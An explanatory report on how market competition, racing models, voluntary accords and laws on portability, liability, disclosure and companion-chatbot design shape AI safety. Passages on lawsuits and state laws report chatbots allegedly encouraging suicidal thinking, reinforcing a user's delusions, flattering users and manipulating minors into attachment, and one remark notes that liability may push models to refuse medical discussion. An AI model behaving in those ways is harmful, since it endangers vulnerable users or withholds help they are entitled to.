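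Large fixed commitments, such as debt, can make a gamble even more attractive. Suppose a developer owes $10 billion and its ordinary business is worth $22 billion, so its owners would keep $12 billion after paying the debt. They could instead give up that business for a gamble with a 10 percent chance of producing one worth $100 billion and a 90 percent chance of producing nothing. The gamble would leave them with an average of $9 billion after debt, so they stay with the ordinary business. If a price war cuts the value of the ordinary business to $12 billion, they would keep only $2 billion from it, so they prefer the gamble. Without the debt, they would still choose the ordinary business, since $12 billion is more than the $10 billion the gamble is worth on average.

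Developers may race even when they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they work toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more firms leads the firms to put a larger share into speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. In an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so the firm "may as well participate" and hope to win.

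In *The Suicide Region*, Tan (2025) concludes that such a race stops only if those who cause the ruin have to pay for it, and calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But liability works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns.

The value of arriving early, κ, may matter as much as the size of the prize. In Gan's model, halving κ lowers the chance of catastrophe to 49 percent, and doubling it raises the chance to 81 percent. A low κ seems plausible for today's models, because customers leave even the best ones within months. AI that speeds up its own development could make κ much higher, since the first developer to have it might never lose its lead. Commoditization may therefore ease competition over ordinary products but not the race to build that kind of AI.

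### Less money for safety research

In Gan's model, safety research gets only 5 percent of computing power. Half of all learning about safety happens without dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. If thin margins led developers to cut that share to 1.25 percent, learning would slow by a quarter and the chance of catastrophe would rise from 75 to about 89 percent. Part of the increase comes from developers racing faster, because they would learn less from each month of delay and so have less reason to wait.

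Raising safety's share has the opposite problem, because developers would also speed up. If every developer had to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, they would increase capability research from 50 to 75 percent, using computing power that would otherwise serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, compared with 4 percent if a common rule also limited speed.

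Thin margins could also leave developers with less money for capability research. Gan's model leaves this out because it assumes that computing power keeps growing. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, which varies firms' resources, more resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk of disaster depends on the size of the market. UChicago Harris reports that when there are few firms, extra resources can make the outcome safer by letting firms pay for safety as well as speed. Low profits therefore look most harmful to safety in a market with few developers, where they could partly cancel the benefit of having few competitors.

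Investors can also cover the shortfall for years, as they have for developers that spend more than they earn. The effect on safety depends on what the investors want. If they want a large advance in capabilities, safety research may be the first thing cut.

### Waiting when a rival is close behind

A developer is more willing to slow down if it expects its rivals to slow down too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that can see and respond to each other's progress. Safety knowledge advances at a steady speed, slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever either firm's models get ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. The firms can race at full speed or advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

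Whether firms race or keep pace with safety depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of it. In the simplest version, the danger is the same however far ahead they are. Pacing can't last if the danger is below (1 − g)(α − β), and permanent racing can't last if it is above (1 − g)α. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full speed, α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers that profit. Between the two limits, either can last, depending on what each firm expects the other to do.

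The table applies these formulas to invented yearly rates, with safety advancing at half of full speed.

| Market | α | β | Pacing can't last if yearly danger is below | Racing can't last if yearly danger is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 40% | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| Buyers pay less for capability | 20% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Buyers switch more readily to the better model | 40% | 36% | 2% | 20% |

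When buyers stop paying for more capability, both limits fall and restraint becomes easier. When buyers switch between developers more readily, only the lower limit falls. The firms can then agree on restraint at lower levels of danger, because they gain little by advancing together, but they can also keep racing as before. When firms are closely matched, one that delays alone loses a lot, but they can still agree to delay together.

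Pacing also has to start early. If models are already far ahead of safety, safety would take so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing.

Restraint is harder when a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. With the table's starting values (a discount rate of 30 percent a year and a yearly danger of 11 percent), pacing can then last only if the firms deploy new models within about six months. At a danger of 15 percent, they could take about three years. OpenAI's October release of mathematics from an unreleased model shows that developers have capabilities their rivals can't observe.

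Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman had concluded the opposite, that developers take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities. In their model of the race, each developer chooses its safety level only once, so it can't reward a rival's restraint or punish a rival for racing. Fudenberg and Koh's version seems closer to a market where developers release new models every few months.

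There is little evidence on how people behave in such a race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which 338 participants played in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. An unsafe move also earned the player more immediately but raised their risk of a setback at the end, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. After five rounds, the game had a one in five chance of ending each round.

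The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. Players acted no more safely when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Looking for other patterns afterward, the researchers found that players chose the unsafe option more often after their opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also tended to choose it more often, but this result was borderline. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, and it didn't hold for players whose own last move had been unsafe.

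The stronger result, that players copy an opponent's unsafe moves, fits Fudenberg and Koh's account, in which each side's restraint depends on what the other does. But players' unsafe moves risked setbacks only for themselves, so the experiment didn't test how people behave when one player's recklessness can ruin everyone. Every pair also played under the same competitive rules, so the experiment can't show whether closer competition makes people less safe.

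### Holding back alone

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally under certain conditions. In September, its chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom and that developers must slow the improvement of their models. Amodei also defended building powerful AI, partly because holding back could let authoritarian governments build it instead. According to Fudenberg and Koh, the heads of OpenAI, Google's AI division and xAI soon supported a slower pace, while critics warned that government intervention could protect the leading firms' profits.

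In Gan's model, a developer has some reason to want a common rule but refuse to slow down alone. If one of the three developers cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Eighteen percentage points is still a large reduction, and the public would benefit from it even if the developer that slowed down lost the race. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that rivals should slow down in response to a credible commitment to caution, but in Gan's model the response depends on the size of the prize. With three developers, rivals slow down in response to a small act of restraint only if the prize is worth more than three times the business each developer keeps whether or not it wins, and they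 speed up if it is worth less. A smaller prize generally makes the race less intense, but it can also make one developer's restraint less effective.

In November 2026, more than 1,000 people signed a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the statement, also cited the February decision. A developer can support a common rule while racing without one and not be hypocritical, since it can prefer a slow race to a fast one and still not want to lose. But a company risks little by supporting a rule that doesn't yet exist, whereas Anthropic could have lost customers under a pause commitment.

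### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, to have an internal team check that its controls work, to hire an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and to set up an independent board committee to oversee the results. Gan notes that the accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. It also doesn't require the companies to publish the audit results.

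In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomes the accord as in many ways a positive step toward self-regulation. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the accord lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. That is a serious weakness, especially if developers also choose and pay their own auditors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how well developers' earlier voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

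In Gan's model, even good audits would not slow the race, because each developer would gain as much from speeding up as before. If the audits made safety research more productive, developers would race faster and lose roughly 26 to 34 percent of the benefit, but they would keep most of it. Gan's model doesn't include the possibility that an audit could find a dangerous fault and lead a company to delay a release. But the accord leaves that decision to the company, and its rivals don't have to wait.

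The signers could try to agree on a slower pace, but competitors that jointly hold back a product risk breaking antitrust law. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of legal action may deter developers from cooperating on safety, even when the law would allow it. A joint pause is harder to defend than shared safety tests because it deliberately delays better products. A pause by these six companies also would not bind the Chinese developers of the best open-weight models, which are only months behind.

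## Laws and standards that change what developers compete on

A government can bind every developer that sells in its territory, whereas the signers of the White House accord can't bind one another. It can also make it easier for customers to switch developers, make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, or require them to publish information that buyers can't otherwise see. Most AI laws that do these things are less than two years old, so the best evidence on how well they might work comes from other industries.

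### Making it easier to leave

In an earlier example, a hospital stayed with developer A after losing a check on drug doses that was worth $5 to it, because leaving would have cost $6. If a law required A to hand over the hospital's records in a form other assistants could use, leaving might cost only $2. The hospital would then leave if it lost the check, so A would do better to keep it.

Until November 2003, Americans who changed mobile companies lost their phone numbers. After companies had to let customers keep them, average prices fell by about 1 percent for the smallest plans, 5 percent for medium ones and 7 percent for the largest, according to Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011). Sean Lyons's *Measuring the Benefits of Mobile Number Portability* (2006) compared countries and found that customers switched more under such rules where a transfer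 took five days or less, but not where it took longer. A similar rule for AI would probably have less effect, because a phone number works equally well on any network, while notes written for one model may be less useful to another.

The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, lets business customers leave a cloud service on two months' notice and normally complete the move within 30 days. From January 12, 2027, providers can't charge them for switching. The law defines cloud services broadly enough that it probably covers many AI products sold to companies. But providers can withhold their trade secrets, and no rule requires a rival's agent to be able to interpret the exported files.

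The Digital Markets Act (DMA) puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", companies that control how businesses reach their customers. On December 8, 2026, the European Commission named Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers. They have six months to comply with rules on moving data and switching software, and face fines of up to 10 percent of worldwide revenue (Kirkwood, *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight*, 2026). The Commission found that the two companies' proprietary technology makes it hard to switch (Data Governance Signal, *Commission designates AWS and Microsoft Azure as the first DMA gatekeepers*). Many companies buy their models through these clouds, so the decision could make it somewhat easier for them to change developers. The EU's antitrust chief, Teresa Ribera, has also raised the possibility of requiring cloud companies to let customers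 use competitors' services at the same time (The News International, *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA*, 2026).

The DMA is harder to apply to assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. It covers only listed kinds of service, such as search engines and virtual assistants, and ICLE, a law and economics research center, points out that a standalone assistant has to fit one of them before its developer can become a gatekeeper for it. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission has made AI a priority in enforcing the act. For now, European consumers rely mostly on their older right to a copy of the personal data they have given a company. Under regulators' guidance, this right doesn't cover conclusions the company has drawn from the data, so users may get their chats but not the profile an assistant has built from them.

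Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that fewer than 1 percent of cloud customers changed provider each year. It recommended investigating whether Amazon and Microsoft should face special rules. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which allows it to impose such rules. The designation covers the AI answers in Google's search results but not the Gemini app. Narayanan and Kapur argue that American and British regulators have looked mainly at chips, clouds and models, while lock-in is forming in the products built on them. They want rules on portability and on disclosing switching costs before customers become dependent. They expect large companies' purchasing departments to demand portability before signing contracts, so those companies may not need the rules.

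The main drawback of portability is the risk to privacy. A tool that exports a user's whole memory in one step gives the same file to anyone who breaks into the account. Phone companies had a similar problem when criminals persuaded them to transfer victims' numbers and then intercepted security codes from banks. American regulators tightened the identity checks in 2023. A waiting period would help prevent theft, but Lyons's result suggests that slow transfers would lose much of the benefit to competition. Memory also contains other people's secrets, such as a friend's illness, and the friend has no say in where they go.

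Easier switching can also hurt third parties. Drivers who could choose among several nearby emissions stations got more lenient tests. Similarly, customers who can switch AI developers in a day can avoid one whose safeguards inconvenience them.

### Making developers pay for harm

The developer in the earlier example didn't build a $3 million safeguard that would have prevented $10 million of harm, because it would have gained only $2.5 million, equal to 20 percent of that harm through buyers' choices and 5 percent through lower liability. If new rules let victims of 30 percent of the harm win in court and recover half their losses, the liability share rises to 15 percent. The safeguard is then worth $3.5 million to the developer, so it builds it. But if buyers expect compensation and become less careful, so that the share from their choices falls from 20 to 14 percent, the safeguard is worth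 only $2.9 million and the developer leaves it out again.

American courts are still deciding what that share is for chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which runs a companion app, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead in May 2025. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several others, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

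The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that GPT-4o encouraged their son's suicidal thinking and that OpenAI cut short its safety testing to release the model ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility, saying that ChatGPT urged Adam many times to seek help and that he broke its terms of use. Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, over suicides and delusions.

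In another case, the estate of Suzanne Adams, who was not a ChatGPT user, sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2025. It alleges that before her son killed her, ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. A win for the estate would require developers to pay for some harm to third parties, which their customers give them little reason to prevent.

When a developer settles a lawsuit, it pays, but its competitors don't learn which designs are safe. Plaintiffs also have to show that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult when the person was already ill. Liability can even discourage testing, because a developer that measured sycophancy and released the model anyway looks worse in court than one that never measured it. A law requiring the test would remove that reason to avoid it.

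Europe is making such claims easier. A revised EU directive covers software and AI systems sold from December 9, 2026. Injured people have to prove that a defect caused them damage, which can include medically recognized psychological harm, but they don't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence. The directive doesn't cover free, open-source software supplied outside a business, and it doesn't compensate companies that lose money because of a model's mistake. The Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

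The main drawback of liability is that it can make models more cautious than users want. If developers have to pay damages for bad medical advice but earn little from good advice, some will have their models refuse to discuss medicine at all.

### Publishing what buyers can't see

Three American states have passed laws that make large developers disclose how they manage the most serious risks.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties |
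|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. California and New York require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a framework.

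SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. A developer can still advertise its commitment to safety instead of paying for a safeguard, but it could face legal action if it misrepresents how it handles catastrophic risk.

The penalties are small, however. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, and New York has the same cap for a first violation. If a developer could earn $20 million by launching a week early, it would still profit after paying a $1 million fine. Bad publicity might deter it more than the fine.

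These laws probably won't influence buyers the way restaurant grades did in Los Angeles. Each grade was a single letter about a risk to the diner, whereas each developer writes its own safety framework, a long document about catastrophes that few customers would pay to prevent. Regulators, journalists and investors are more likely to use the frameworks.

Audits could do more if auditors look for faults as well as compliance. In Burnat and Davidson's model, enough audit pressure eliminated the harm even when customers were locked in. But a developer with a weak framework could pass an audit that only checked whether it had followed that framework.

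Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this with polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. The same arrangement could work for AI audits, although judging an AI model is harder than measuring smoke, and a public body would need enough expertise to recheck the results.

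Disclosure takes staff time and can help attackers if a report describes a weakness too precisely. Strict incident rules may also discourage staff from writing problems down, which is one reason to protect whistleblowers.

### Limiting designs that hold attention

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. When they know a user is a minor, they must also take measures against sexually explicit images and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

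The three-hour reminder will reach few people, since text users in the trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab averaged 4.4 minutes a day. Someone who turns to a chatbot for comfort every evening could become dependent on it without seeing a reminder. An earlier version of SB 243 would have restricted rewards at unpredictable intervals and other features that encourage heavy use, but legislators removed those provisions.

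New York has required similar reminders for users of all ages since November 2025. A Washington State law that takes effect in January 2027 goes further for minors. It bars companion chatbots from using manipulation to prolong an emotional relationship, such as praising a child excessively to build attachment or prompting the child to come back for company. A developer that uses return visits as a training signal could break that rule unintentionally, so it would have reason to test for this behavior before launch. Oregon also passed a companion-chatbot law in 2026.

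In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies to explain how they measure and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. The next month, senators introduced the GUARD Act, a bill to ban such chatbots for minors. The EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that uses manipulation to distort people's behavior since February 2025, but only where it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, a threshold that a little flattery each day might never reach.

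Rules that protect minors make companies determine which users are minors, which usually means collecting more data about all users. Rules against "excessive" praise are hard to apply because the same warm answer can comfort one user and mislead another. Limits on particular features are easier to enforce, but developers can replace a banned feature with another that holds attention just as well.

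### The same minimum for every rival

The two equal sellers in the opening example could afford the scam filter only if a law required both to run it. The EU's AI Act comes closest to such a law for frontier models. Since August 2025, it has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. That is up to $900 million for a developer with $30 billion in revenue, compared with California's $1 million.

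The United States has no equivalent federal standard as of December 2026. Members of Congress have proposed several.

A standard with fixed costs favors large developers. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. A developer that sells 1,000 trillion tokens pays half a cent per million tokens, while one that sells 10 trillion pays 50 cents, a quarter of the $2 it costs to supply them. The state laws avoid much of this disadvantage by exempting smaller developers from some duties. But an exempt developer can take risks that its larger rivals can't, and once it releases a model's weights, nobody can recall them. A threshold based on a model's capability would target the danger more directly than one based on revenue, but small developers would then face the fixed cost again.

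Large developers' support for regulation therefore attracts suspicion. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that companies seeking both new rules and an antitrust exemption were "asking for barriers to entry" (Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). That may well be true, but a rule can protect both the public and the leading companies' profits. How it affects new entrants depends on details such as who is exempt and who pays for audits.

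### When developers may agree among themselves

Without a common standard, developers could try to agree on one themselves. Under American antitrust law, courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. Felstead expects most safety cooperation, including joint testing and sharing reports of accidents, to survive a rule-of-reason review. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025.

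If developers agreed to charge $2.10 so that they could all afford the scam filter, the agreement would probably be illegal, even if they spent all of the extra ten cents on the filter. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected a similar defense from an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low prices endangered the public.

A joint pause restricts output. Felstead compares four ways to arrange one:

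| How the pause comes about | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides on its own | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause when a model fails a safety test | High, because courts could condemn it automatically |
| Each developer promises the same outside auditor to pause when any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though objective tests might persuade a court to weigh the benefits |
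| A law requires the pause | None |

Existing protections still leave developers that cooperate exposed to antitrust suits. Under a 1993 law, courts judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and the ventures can limit damages to the actual loss instead of three times that amount. But the law excludes agreements that restrict the sale of products. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Developers can still ask the department how it would respond to a specific plan, but its answer wouldn't stop a customer from suing, and customers have already sued.

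In September 2026, four consumers brought a class action, Buist v. Anthropic, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google of illegally agreeing to slow down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety talks would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the next day an OpenAI executive confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", but they don't allege that the safety concerns are fake.

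The plaintiffs say the slowdown made their subscriptions less valuable. If it happened, they have a point, because buyers have received most of the gains from competition as better models instead of lower prices. But companies can publicly support a slower pace and work together on safety tests without agreeing to delay products. The outcome may depend on what the companies discussed in those weeks.

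The companies have also asked Congress and regulators for an antitrust exemption, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). Senators had tried earlier in the year to add a narrow exemption to the annual defense bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, and the most common view was that official guidance would be enough. One noted that industries have a long history of using safety to justify standards that harm competition.

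Guidance seems sufficient for shared tests and warnings, where the main obstacle is uncertainty. It is a weak basis for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs could still sue and a later administration could reverse it. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 law to allow pauses that are temporary, open to review and tied to a specific danger. A pause required by law would be legally safer still, and it would bind developers that refused to sign an agreement. The Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that even the plaintiffs in the Buist case say they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation.

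### Which tools reach which harms

| Tool | Harm to users | Harm to third parties | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portability | Helps when users can notice the fault | Little help, and may weaken safeguards | Little help |
| Liability | Helps when victims can prove the cause | Helps when victims can identify the model | Weak, because damages could exceed what a developer owns |
| Disclosure and audits | Little so far, since the state laws focus on the gravest risks | Little so far | Can reveal danger, but doesn't slow the race |
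| Design rules | Help mainly minors | Little help | Little help |
| Common minimum standards | Help if they cover finished products | The best fit, since no rival can undercut them | The best fit, if they also limit speed |

The least protected people are victims of ordinary misuse. Someone who loses their savings to an AI-written scam usually can't find out which model wrote it, so liability rarely reaches the developer. The loss is also far too small to fall under the state laws, which address disasters.

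Adults who depend on an assistant have little more protection. None of the American laws described here requires a developer to disclose whether it trains its models to increase return visits or gives its staff targets for the number of daily users. Regulators could use that information to see where to look for harm, and it would cost developers little to provide.

No law in force limits how fast developers improve their models. In Gan's model, requiring more safety research achieved much less without such a limit. A limit in one country would not cover developers elsewhere.
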